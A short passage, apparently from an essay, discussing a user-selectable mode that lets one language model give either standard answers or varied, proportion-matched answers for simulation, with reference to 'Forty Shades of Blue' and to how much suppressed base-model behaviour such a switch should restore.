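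One model could serve both purposes if users could choose the behaviour they need. In *Forty Shades of Blue*, leaving out the role number makes the model answer in the standard way, which suits a question such as the date of Einstein's birthday. A similar switch for simulation would have to produce varied answers in the right proportions. Developers would also have to decide how much of the base model's other behaviour it may restore, including text that they used post-training to suppress.
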